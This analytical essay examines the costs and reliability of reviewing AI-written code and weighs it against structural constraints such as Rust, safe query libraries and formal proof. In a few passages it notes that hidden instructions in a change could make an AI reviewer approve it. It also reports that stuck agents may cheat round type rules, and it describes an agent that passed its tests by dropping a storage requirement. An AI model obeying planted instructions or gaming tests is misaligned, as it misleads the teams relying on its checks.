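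Vendors report better figures, mostly from Martian's online benchmark, which tracks how developers respond to AI comments. Butler (2026) reports in *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* that the AI reviewer Greptile had a precision of 76.2% and a catch rate of 50.6%. CodeRabbit, a competitor, reports a precision of 49.2% across about 300,000 changes in early 2026, meaning that about half its comments led to a code change. Qodo, a third vendor, cautions in *AI code review benchmarks* that whether developers act on a comment is only a proxy for whether it is correct, and that the tools review different mixes of projects. Developers may accept a mistaken suggestion because that is quicker than disputing it.

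Anthropic uses its own AI reviewer on nearly every change. According to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate is higher if engineers ignore some wrong findings without marking them.

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the product's documentation, gives an average cost of $15 to $25 per review, and each review takes about 20 minutes. A human review that takes 48 minutes at $75 an hour costs $60. A team can also have the tool review a change again after every push. With four pushes per change, the AI reviews would cost $60 to $100, at least as much as the human review.

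A single AI review can still be worth buying at a lower defect rate than a human review. With the earlier figures for human review ($75 per change, 60% of defects caught and a loss of $5,000 per escaped defect), human review is worth paying for when more than 2.5% of changes have a defect. For an AI reviewer that costs $20 per change, catches a third of defects and wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, the threshold is about 1.3%, counting ten minutes of a developer's time per flag as a cost. The threshold is lower because this AI review costs less than a third as much as human review, even though it catches far fewer defects.

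### When two checkers miss the same defect

A second checker should help, but how much depends on how often the two miss the same defects. If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects and their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same defects, the combined miss rate stays at 30%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the rate is halfway between, at 19.5%.

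Adding reviewers has diminishing returns, even when they are independent. Suppose two reviewers each have the 70% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the first example, and the team examines everything that either one flags. The second reviewer adds 10.5 defects to the first's 35, but also about 86 false alarms to the first's 95. Each extra defect takes about an hour and a half of human time, compared with 37 minutes for each defect the first reviewer catches. If the team examined only what both flag, it would get about 10 false alarms but miss 51% of the defects.

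Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), analyzed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but their majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

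Copies of the same model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents running on the same model. Ten forecasters with that correlation provide about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or 1.4, independent ones. These numbers come from forecasting and a law exam and may not apply to code review, but they are a reason not to count ten approvals from one model as ten independent opinions.

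Song tested the effect on review directly, using 150 errors planted in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. The gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model.

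Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that the choice of reviewer can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. One of the two models then read each solution without running it and submitted a final version.

| Share of final programs that passed hidden tests | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
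| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude writes | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex writes | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of its own work fixed three programs and broke three, while Codex's review of Claude's work fixed three and broke thirteen. When a reviewer can rewrite the code, a false alarm can introduce a defect, which is worse than wasting ten minutes. Codex did benefit from reviewing its own work, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. The cheapest way to get good programs was to have Claude write them without a review, at $0.23 per problem. A Codex draft with a Claude review cost $0.44 and passed slightly less often. These were short contest problems, which can be reviewed without knowledge of a larger codebase.

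*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written changes on GitHub that had received an AI review, about 9% of the agent-written changes it found. The same product wrote and reviewed 84% of these AI-reviewed changes. A product can run on several models, so this doesn't prove that a model was checking its own work. Convenience is a likely reason, since the reviewer comes with the tool the team already uses.

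### Whether AI review can replace human review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argued in June 2026 that agents can serve every purpose of review, including spreading knowledge, at lower cost than people. Monperrus considers human review of agent code a dead end, because reviewers approve whatever looks right while the queue keeps growing. As agents catch more defects, human reviewers also have fewer left to find but cost as much as before. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code, so the dispute is mainly about routine changes.

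The paper presents no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs. The share of these that agents could fix rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But agents on SWE-bench get a description of each bug, while a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. Pereira and colleagues built their review test from SWE-bench bugs, and the best reviewers found only a third of them. They tested different models, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but an agent's ability to fix bugs is still poor evidence that it can find them. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide what merges.

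Yu and colleagues found evidence of habituation, which gives some support to the claim that human review has become a formality. But at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers became more likely to send changes back after the firms started using coding agents.

The economic claim depends on which defects the AI reviewer catches. Suppose that 3% of changes have a defect, and the other figures for human review are as before. Without AI, an average human review prevents a loss of $90 and costs $75. Now an AI reviewer goes first and removes a third of the defects:

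| Which defects the AI reviewer removes | Loss prevented by a later human review costing $75 |
| --- | --- |
| Only those a person would have caught | $40 |
| An even mix | $60 |
| Only those a person would have missed | $90 |

In the first two cases, Monperrus is right that human review is no longer worthwhile. In the last, it is as useful as before. Kumar's results support the last case, because the models missed at least 69% of what human reviewers had flagged. CR-Bench-v2 also supports it, because the AI reviewers found some bugs that had escaped human review. Neither study had people and models review the same random sample of changes, which would be necessary to tell which row of the table applies. Even then, a routine change with a much lower defect rate might not justify human review.

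Monperrus accepts that an agent may silently approve a faulty change, and proposes requiring several agents, perhaps built on different models, to agree before a merge. The evidence on shared errors suggests that this would help less than the number of agents implies. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in a change telling the AI reviewer to approve it, and that no complete defence exists. Adding reviewers doesn't help against this attack if the same hidden text fools all of them.

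Most organisations seem to pay for both kinds of review. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that …* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey that the publisher LeadDev released in November 2026. It covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review, so it benefits if readers conclude that review is a bottleneck or that an agent shouldn't check its own work.

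In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. The manual reviews may not be thorough, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

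Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, while 30% said they track AI computing use. An organisation that doesn't count escaped defects knows what its AI reviewer costs, but it has no good way to estimate *d* for the AI or its people, or to tell which of them it could do without.

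## Rules that rule out a whole class of error

A structural constraint that works stops every error of the kind it covers, so the team has no catch rate to estimate. The team still needs to know exactly which errors the constraint covers and how code could bypass it.

| Constraint | What it excludes | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory-safe language | Access to memory the program shouldn't touch | The compiler, and checks while the program runs | Crashes, faulty logic, code marked as exempt |
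| Safe library | Misuse of one dangerous operation | The type checker, and a ban on using the operation directly | Mistakes inside the library |
| Dependency rule | Forbidden links between modules | A test that reads each module's imports | Links that don't appear in the imports |
| Run-time permission | Actions the program has no right to take | The operating system or database | Misuse of the rights it does have |
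| Formal proof | Behaviour that contradicts a stated property | A proof checker | Properties that nobody stated |

### Memory-safe languages

A program stores an array of 42 values in 42 neighbouring slots of memory and finds a value by counting slots from the start. C and C++ do not automatically stop it from looking up value 50 and reading whatever lies past the end. An attacker who controls which position is looked up can sometimes read secrets or take over the program. A related error, use-after-free, occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may now hold something else.

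Careful programming doesn't reliably prevent these errors. Kern gives the example of a short C function that adds two numbers to get a position in an array. It checks that both numbers are non-negative, then that their sum is non-negative, then that the sum is within the array. The second check is meant to catch overflow, where a sum too large for its type wraps round to a negative number. But the C standard allows compilers to assume that this kind of overflow never happens, so gcc deletes the second check as redundant. The finished program then reads far outside the array, even though the source code would look careful to a reviewer who read every line.

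In memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go, an array carries its own length, and the program checks each position against that length before using it. If the position is out of range, the program stops or reports an error. Kern says these checks often have a negligible effect on speed. To prevent use-after-free, Java and Go free memory only when nothing in the program refers to it. Rust's compiler works out how long each piece of data will exist and rejects any program in which a reference could outlast its data.

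An attacker might still crash such a program by sending it a bad position. Rust also lets programmers use a few dangerous operations inside blocks marked `unsafe`, because low-level jobs such as controlling hardware require them. The compiler can't guarantee memory safety there, so Rust is a complete constraint only for code outside those blocks.

### The evidence from Android

Google has written much of Android's new low-level code in Rust instead of C++. Vander Stoep (2025) estimates in *Rust in Android* that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one, or 0.2 per million lines, and fixed it before release.

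An estimate based on a single vulnerability is imprecise, but luck can't explain such a large gap. If the true density were 1 per million lines, Google should have found about five vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would have been only 4%. Even that density would be a thousandth of the figure for C and C++. The age of the code is a bigger problem for the comparison, because people have had many more years to search the C and C++ code. Still, if Google had so far found only one in ten of the Rust vulnerabilities, the density would be 2 per million lines, a 500th of the figure for C and C++.

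The one vulnerability was in an `unsafe` block. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If they had as many vulnerabilities per line as the C and C++ code, they would contain about 200. Vander Stoep suggests that they have fewer because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them and because reviewers give them extra attention.

Google also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by Android's own developers, many of whom work in both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, Google rolled back Rust ones about a quarter as often as C++ ones. If the language caused these differences, its constraints would save money on review as well as on fixing errors.

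Google didn't assign the languages at random, however, so the projects may differ. Rust may be more common in new, self-contained components, while many C++ changes modify old code where any edit is risky. The programmers may differ too. Many contribute in both languages, but the figures don't compare each person's Rust with the same person's C++. Vander Stoep thinks review of Rust became faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team gained expertise, which means that both the programmers and the language affect the result. Comparing the same engineers building similar new components in both languages would separate these effects better.

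Easier projects and better programmers could hardly explain a thousandfold difference in memory-safety vulnerabilities, though they could plausibly explain much of a fourfold difference in rollbacks. The mechanism behind the drop in vulnerabilities is also known. Outside `unsafe` blocks, the compiler rejects the faulty code or adds the missing check, whoever wrote it. This should also work on agent-written code, although the Android figures don't list it separately.

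### Type rules applied while the model writes

A coding agent normally runs the type checker on code it has already written. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the type rules earlier, while the model was still writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one. After each pick, a checker tested whether the unfinished program could still be completed without type errors. If it couldn't, the software discarded the token and picked another.

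An ordinary type checker can't do this, because it is built to check finished programs. In one example, the model CodeLlama stored a number under the name `num` and then wrote `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` requires text, so CodeLlama's intended continuation, `, 10)`, would have caused a type error. The new checker searched for operations that turn a number into text and found `.toString()`. It accepted that continuation, and CodeLlama completed the program correctly.

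Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on short programming problems in TypeScript. When the models wrote programs from a description, the type rules reduced the number that failed to compile by 75% on one set of problems and by 56% on the other. Removing every syntax error would have reduced it by only 9% and 5%.

The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% of its earlier value on average, because most wrong programs compile. On one set of problems, for example, 30.5% of the programs that the model Gemma 2 27B wrote were wrong, but only 2.4% failed to compile. Type rules could therefore have raised its pass rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, and they raised it by 1.7. The gain was larger, 37% on average, when the task was to repair a program that didn't compile.

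The technique sometimes backfired. After the checker blocked CodeLlama from calling a function that didn't exist, the model called a different one and kept adding calls without ever finishing the line. The prototype increased the median time per problem by 39% on one problem set and 52% on the other. All six models are now old, and stronger ones would gain less because they make fewer type errors on problems this short. The technique also requires access to the model's token probabilities. Requiring code to pass the type checker before merging gives the same guarantee without these drawbacks, so the main benefit of applying the rules earlier is fewer failed attempts.

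### Libraries that allow only safe use

Types can enforce more than memory safety. Python's `LiteralString` does this for database queries, and Kern describes how Google has generalised the idea. Some operations, including database queries, are safe only if the programmer ensures that a certain condition holds. Google puts each such operation inside a small library that ensures the condition itself, so that people who use the library can't violate that condition by accident.

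Google's query library has its own version of `LiteralString`, called `TrustedSqlString`. An expert can verify with a short argument that a `TrustedSqlString` contains only text from the source code, because it starts with text a developer wrote and only more such text can be added. An automated check blocks calls to the original, unsafe query function except from modules on a central list. A team of experts reviews the whole module before adding it to the list.

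Kern says that the hundreds of Google applications that use these query libraries have had no reported SQL injection vulnerability in more than a decade. Google used a similar approach against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser. Hundreds of complex web applications built this way have averaged less than one such report a year in total. These figures count only reported vulnerabilities, and Kern gives no matched group of applications without the libraries. But injection and cross-site scripting rank among the most dangerous software weaknesses year after year, so having so few reports across so many applications for so long is strong evidence that the approach works.

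A determined programmer can still get round the rule by writing a function that reads untrusted text character by character, looks up each one in a table of approved characters, and assembles a `TrustedSqlString` from the results. Some languages leave other gaps. Java, for example, has features that let one part of a program alter another's private data.

Kern has found that this hardly matters in practice, because such code is so obviously wrong that trusted developers don't write it. The method protects well-meaning people from mistakes and isn't meant to stop malicious people. Coding agents don't clearly belong to either group, and one that can't resolve a type error might cheat, as stuck agents did in Vaid's experiments. So a team that relies on these libraries may also need checks for the known ways around them.

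### Dependency rules and run-time permissions

A dependency rule controls which parts of a program may use which others. The online shop might divide its program into web pages, order logic and database code. Pages may call the order logic, and the order logic may call the database code, but pages may not call the database code directly. If every function in the order logic checks who is making the request, no page can reach the database without that check.

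A tool such as ArchUnit enforces the rule by checking each module's imports and failing the build if it finds a forbidden one. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* suggests running these tests before the agent commits its code, and OpenAI uses similar rules in a codebase that its agents write. But the tests check only imports. If an agent added a function to the order logic that ran any query a page sent it, the tests would still pass and the rule would no longer protect anything. The evidence for these rules is mostly practitioners' experience, with no data comparable to Android's vulnerability counts.

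Run-time permissions apply to the program after the team has released it. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, offer row-level security, which adds a condition to every query. The shop could pass the visitor's identity to the database at login and set a rule that lets each customer read only their own orders. If customer 7 then typed `8` into the faulty order page, the database would return nothing. The rule makes up for the missing permission check on that page and for any missing from other pages, including ones that agents haven't written yet.

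The program can still misuse the rights it has, for instance by cancelling a customer's own order by mistake. The rule can also break working features. A monthly sales report that runs with one customer's permissions would show a total far too low, without any error message.

*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), a paper on Google's experience, argues for building safety into deployment tools and the production platform as well as languages and libraries. Android's Rust vulnerability shows why more than one layer helps. Android's memory allocator places forbidden zones around some blocks of memory, so a program that runs past the end of one of these blocks crashes before it can corrupt anything. Attackers could not have exploited the vulnerability on devices with this protection, even if Google had released the vulnerable code.

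### Formal proof

A formal proof can establish any property that someone can express mathematically. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data compression program. Its essential property is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the exact original. Tests can confirm this for some inputs, but a proof covers all of them. The project's proof is in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The core of the checker, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each step according to the rules of logic, regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote the proof.

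Such proofs used to take a great deal of human work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The proofs cover the compiled code, which is what the computer runs. But a library can satisfy every stated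 security property and still give wrong answers.

Mathematics shows how far this kind of checking can go. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that wrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems and many minor ones in the published arguments. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the result has 43.1 million lines and that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than a century of working time to read it.

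Nobody needs to read the whole proof, because the kernel would reject it if it contained a mistake. People do need to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a statement can be wrong. It gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

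Lean accepts that code as a statement but would reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Xena looked at 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

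The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Reading them all at 200 lines an hour would take 28 hours, though definitions this dense should be read more slowly. Until someone checks them carefully, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the statement false.

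### Why software seldom has a complete specification

Mathematicians usually know what they want to prove before they start, whereas a company that orders software usually has only a rough description of what the software should do. Kern explains that most specifications are informal prose about the main tasks users will carry out. They don't cover every required behaviour, and they rarely define exactly what the software must not do.

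The shop's specification might be the sentence "customers can look up their past orders". That leaves open whether the page should include cancelled orders, or orders placed as a guest before the customer opened an account. A complete specification would have to cover hundreds of such details, which would change with the business. It could easily become as long as the program and contain as many mistakes.

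A formal proof can be worthless if the specification omits a requirement. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed its tests, and it would also have passed formal verification if the specification had omitted the same requirement.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying and modelling the software. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if customers agree. In one of their examples, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have a model express some of Anthropic's code in Lean, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. A proof may also apply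 to a simplified model that differs from the real program.

In *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, people review a statement of what the software should do, an agent writes the code, and a proof checker confirms that the code matches the statement. Tests cover whatever the team can't prove. The project's diagram shows people spending more time on planning and much less on review, but its proportions are illustrative, not measured.

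This approach slows the growth of review work only if each statement covers many changes. If every change needs its own statement, people still have to read something new each time, and review work still grows with *N*. A statement such as "no customer can read another customer's orders" applies to every change the shop makes, so people review it once and the proof checker can enforce it from then on.

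### What constraints cost

Designing a constraint takes scarce expertise. At Google, a small team of security experts maintains the safe libraries for thousands of developers. The libraries have to cover nearly everything those developers need, or requests for exceptions would overwhelm the experts. A small company can avoid most of this work by adopting a language or framework that already has the protection built in. It still has to design any rules specific to its business.

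Old code often takes the most work to bring under a new rule. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* says that controls are most needed, and hardest to add, in systems with years of accumulated shortcuts. Android's experience suggests that a team doesn't have to convert everything. By using safer languages for new code, Google cut memory-safety errors from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (Kern) and below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep), while much of the older code remained in C and C++. A team can introduce a dependency rule in a similar way, by listing the existing violations and blocking only new ones.

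Rules also need maintenance. As they accumulate, they can contradict each other, and a template that many projects have copied can fall out of date. It's hard to tell whether a rule that never blocks anything is unnecessary or broken. A team can check that the rule works by deliberately violating it in a trial change, just as mutation testing checks tests by planting faults in the code.

Any rule strict enough to exclude a whole class of error will probably block some sound changes. The shop might want a tool in which its analysts type their own database queries. The query library would reject it because those queries don't come from the source code, so someone would have to approve an exception. Suppose one change in 200 needs an exception and each exception takes an expert two hours. Exceptions then take 10 hours a month at 1,000 changes a month, and 100 hours at 10,000. Exceptions are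 a form of per-output review, so the expert time they take grows in proportion to *N* unless the experts extend the library to cover the common cases.

A mistake in a rule affects everything that depends on the rule. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes such a mistake in Lean's kernel. In July 2026, someone published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences, and Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, and anyone who exploited this could prove any statement, including false ones. A second checker, written independently, also accepted the proof, because the version used had a different bug that let it through.

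A faulty checker is easier to correct than a reviewer's blind spot, because the team can repair the checker in one place and rerun it on everything it had accepted. Lean's developers, for example, had a fix ready an hour after receiving a bug report. When a reviewer has a blind spot, the team may have to search thousands of old changes for whatever got through. A faulty run-time permission is harder to recover from than a faulty checker, since repairing it doesn't recover data that has already leaked.

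Lean has since added four more kernels. Claude wrote one of them, under close supervision, and proved that its checking rules are consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). This rules out programming mistakes in that kernel, but the compiler that builds it could still have a bug. To reduce that risk, the developers translated the kernel into Rust, since two unrelated compilers are unlikely to share a bug. Most companies couldn't justify this much effort for an ordinary rule, but they could at least have a second expert review the few libraries that everything else depends on.

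### Turning review findings into rules

Even a perfect rule covers only what someone has stated. The shop had no rule against customers typing in other people's numbers until someone there thought of that possibility, so the agent had none to follow.

*Harness engineering for coding agent users* gives advice much like Danjou's to reviewers: when a problem keeps coming up, the team should improve its controls to make it less likely or impossible. A reviewer who found a second page with a missing permission check could propose row-level security, and nobody would have to look for that mistake again. Agents also reduce the work involved, because they can search past findings for patterns, draft a rule and write the linter that enforces it.

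Turning review findings into rules works well for mistakes that recur in a recognisable form, such as unsafe queries and forbidden imports, but less well for rare, serious ones. If customers are charged twice, a team can't wait for it to happen again before acting, yet it may not know which rule would prevent the next case. If people stop reading changes, the only findings left to turn into rules are the defects that users report.

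Some findings don't lead to a useful rule. If the shop wanted monthly totals and the agent built weekly ones, a reviewer who knew about the request would notice. The team could write a test for monthly totals, but the next misunderstanding will probably be about something else.

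## At what volume a constraint becomes cheaper than review

A constraint can cost more than the errors it prevents. Most of its cost is one-time, while reviewers spend time on every change, so whether it is cheaper than review depends largely on how many changes the team makes.

### The break-even formula

The comparison covers one class of error, such as SQL injection, so *p*, *L* and *d* (again the share that reviewers catch) refer to that error alone. The review cost *r* covers only the time reviewers spend looking for this error, which is a small part of the time they spend on the whole change. For each change, review costs

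*r* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*)

A constraint costs *F* to set up, which the team spreads over *T* months, and *M* a month in upkeep. It also blocks a share *f* of changes that are sound, and each of these costs *c* to sort out. Its coverage *g* is the share of the errors it stops. In practice *g* is usually a little below 1, because teams exempt some code from the rule. The monthly cost is

*F*/*T* + *M* + *N* × [*f* × *c* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *g*)]

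The two options cost the same when the number of changes per month is

*N*\* = (*F*/*T* + *M*) / [*r* + *p* × *L* × (*g* − *d*) − *f* × *c*]

The numerator is the constraint's fixed monthly cost. The denominator is its saving per change, which is the cost of the reviewers' time plus the cost of the extra defects it stops, minus the cost of blocking sound changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe query library costs $60,000 to build and introduce, spread over 12 months, and $2,000 a month to maintain. Reviewers now spend four minutes per change looking for unsafe queries, which costs $5 at $75 an hour. One change in 200 has an unsafe query, reviewers catch 60% of these, and each one that gets through costs $2,000. The library would stop 98% but also block 2% of sound changes, at $40 each. Per change, it would save $5 in review time and $3.80 in unsafe queries that get through,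 but add $0.80 for blocked sound changes, for a net saving of $8. With a fixed cost of $7,000 a month, the library breaks even at 875 changes a month. At 500 changes it costs $3,000 a month more than review, and at 2,000 it costs $9,000 less.

| Change to the illustration | Break-even volume per month |
| --- | --- |
| None | 875 |
| The team spreads the set-up cost over 3 months | 2,750 |
| Set-up costs $6,000 because agents write the rule | About 313 |
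| An escaped defect costs $20,000 | About 166 |
| The rule stops only 73% of the errors | About 1,270 |
| The rule blocks 25% of changes that are sound | Never |

In the last row, blocked changes cost $10 for every change the team makes, while the constraint otherwise saves only $8.80. Higher volume increases the loss, so the team would have to make the rule more precise or exceptions cheaper. The constraint can pay for itself only if *f* is below 22%.

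*T* should reflect how long the rule will stay useful. Three months might be right for a program that the team is about to replace. If a team makes 500 changes in the first month and 10% more each month, it will average 891 a month over the year, so this growth would let the library pay for itself even though the team started well below 875. Even if the library cost nothing to set up, it would still need 250 changes a month to cover its $2,000 of maintenance.

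*LintLLM* (2025) reports a similar crossover for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Checking 80,000 lines with a language model cost about $20. Commercial tools were cheaper only for companies that check more than about 4.8 billion lines a year. At that volume the model would cost about $1.2 million a year, presumably close to the price of the commercial tools. Both options are automated checks, and the prices date from early 2025, but here too the option with the higher fixed cost is cheaper at high volume.

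### Whether a constraint saves reviewing time

The weakest assumption in the example is that reviewers would save $5 per change. They may still read the whole change to check that it does what was asked, and notice an unsafe query along the way. If the library saves them no time, *r* is 0 and the saving per change drops from $8 to $3. The break-even volume then rises to about 2,333 changes a month. A rule that stops only 73% of the errors would then break even at 14,000.

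The formula can also overstate the value of a constraint by comparing it with a review that isn't worth doing. If only one change in 1,000 had an unsafe query, reviewers would spend $5 per change to prevent a loss of $1.20, so the team could tell them to stop looking for unsafe queries. Compared with doing nothing, the library would save only $1.16 per change and would need about 6,000 changes a month to break even, rather than the roughly 1,400 the formula gives.

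Some constraints do save almost all the reading. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which one person directed agents that made 2,087 commits in 37 days. A proof checker examined every proof, and the project recorded no incorrect proof that passed. Nobody had to review the proofs, so the person could concentrate on the statements and the design, where the errors were. A database query, by contrast, can be safe and still fetch the wrong orders, so someone still has to read it. For most product code, *r* is therefore probably closer to zero than the time reviewers say they spend on each kind of error would suggest.

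Better structure might also make the rest of the review cheaper. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI review-and-repair process on 465 agent-written changes with three different models. CodeHealth is a maintainability score from 1 to 10, sold by CodeScene, where Borg works. Each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. That implies a typical healthy change (score 9.7) uses 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one (score 2.8).

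If an AI review costs $20 and its price is proportional to its token use, using 22% fewer tokens saves $4.40 per change. This is more than the query library saves when *r* is 0, and it applies whatever errors the reviewer is looking for. But raising a whole codebase from 2.8 to 9.7 would cost far more than building one library. The study is also observational, and the association disappeared after adjusting for file size. A rule that keeps files small might produce the same saving, but the study did not test the effect of splitting up large files.

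### What an agent-written rule costs

Computing is a tiny part of *F* for a simple rule. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could write 113 real rules for Android's standard linter from plain English descriptions. Each model had five attempts per rule and received the error messages from failed attempts. With reference documentation, the models wrote working versions of 57% to 85% of the rules, at $0.12 to $0.26 per working rule. *KNighter* (2025), a system that writes checkers from past bug fixes in the Linux kernel, cost about $0.24 per fix and produced valid checkers for 39 of 61 fixes.

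Security rules can be much harder to turn into automated checks. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required a checker to flag the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired version, without raising too many false alarms elsewhere. The best combination of model and agent software succeeded on 45% of 300 tasks, and the average was 32%. Too many false alarms accounted for 16% of the analysed failures. One model's success rate was 39.7% with a library of instructions and examples and 8.3% without it, although other differences between the runs may have contributed. Such a library is another fixed cost, but a team can reuse it for many rules.

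Failed rules often look harmless because they miss errors they should report. Fakorede and colleagues found this problem in 87% of the Android rules that compiled but failed their tests. They could detect it because Android's developers had already written tests for each rule. A team with a new rule has to write its own tests, or it may greatly overestimate *g*.

Most of *F* is therefore probably staff time spent deciding what to forbid, testing the rule and converting old code. At $75 an hour, the $6,000 in the illustration pays for 80 hours of this work and the original $60,000 pays for 800. These hours are assumptions, since none of the three studies measured how much work it takes to introduce a rule across a company's codebase.

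Formal proof uses more computing. In *Vero* (2026), agents wrote and proved whole software repositories at a cost of $106 to $464 per fully verified repository, including spending on failures. Some of these costs are estimates because many runs hit a time limit before reporting their usage. Running GPT-5.5 at higher effort cost about three times as much but verified 13.5 times as many repositories, so each verified repository cost less.

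An AI check may be better value than a fixed rule for errors that are hard to define exactly, even at high volume. *Checkstyle+* (2025) added a language model to a standard Java linter and tested the linter with and without it on naming guidelines. The linter alone found 73% of the problems and took 0.89 seconds per file. With the model, it found nearly all of them with almost no false alarms, but took 47 seconds and cost $0.04 per file. At 10,000 five-file changes a month, the model would cost $2,000 a month, the same as the upkeep of the query library. However, naming problems are easier to recognise than most security flaws, so other AI checks may perform much worse.

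### Dividing the errors among the controls

Jarmak recommends giving each class of error to the simplest mechanism that can detect it, while people keep the final decision. Fixed rules handle exact violations, a model handles cases that depend on context, and an agent handles problems that appear only over a sequence of actions. Jarmak describes this order as a convention based on one practitioner's account, without independent measurements, but the cost formulas lead to a similar division.

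Constraints suit errors that are frequent and easy to define, because they soon save more than they cost to set up. Automated checks suit errors that a tool can recognise but nobody can define completely. A human reviewer reads a whole change, so the team has to choose which changes to review rather than which errors to look for. Full review is most useful for changes that are more likely than others to contain rare, expensive errors. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining changes shows whether the constraints and automated checks are missing errors.

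The next example uses invented numbers again:

| Error | Share of changes | Loss per escaped error | Main control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe database query | 0.5% | $2,000 | The query library |
| Ordinary logic mistake | 3% | $3,000 | An AI reviewer on every change |
| Serious misunderstanding of the task | 0.2% | $20,000 | Human review of the riskiest tenth of changes |

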